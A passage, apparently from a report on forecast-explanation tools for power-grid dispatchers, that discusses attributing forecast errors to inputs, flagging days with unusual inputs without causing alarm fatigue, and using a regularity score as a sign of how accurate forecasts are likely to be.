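| Errors higher | Look for a cause outside the inputs, such as new data centres | Investigate the inputs whose shares changed |

After retraining the model, the operator needs a new reference period for each input's share of the forecast. Some evidence supports attributing errors to inputs over time, since this exposed swapped operating-room labels in a hospital's records. Using shares of the forecast as an early warning is more speculative. It would also gain a grid operator little time because outcomes arrive quickly, though it would gain a bank more because defaults take longer to appear.

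Finally, the dispatcher should see a separate warning when the inputs are unusual. The simplest version checks whether each input is within its normal range for the month. But if a model has 20 independent inputs and each is outside its range on 1% of days, a warning will appear on 18% of days, and dispatchers may start to ignore it. The operator could instead calculate how far the day's combined inputs are from those of the most similar past days, and flag only the most unusual 1% of days. This would also catch strange combinations, such as a temperature of 30°C in January. The operator can use past outcomes to check whether the model's errors were larger on the flagged days.

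The warning should appear before any explanation because narratives hid the corrupted household data, but its benefit to dispatchers has only been proposed. There is better evidence that a measure calculated separately from the explanation can give some indication of accuracy. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* scored each series of shop sales by how regular its pattern was, and found that forecasts were more accurate for higher-scoring series. Because such a score rates a whole series, an operator could use it to identify which districts are hard to forecast, but not which days. Neither the warning nor the score would detect the overnight closure of a large plant if the model's inputs looked normal, so a dispatcher should not treat the absence of a warning as a reason to accept the forecast.
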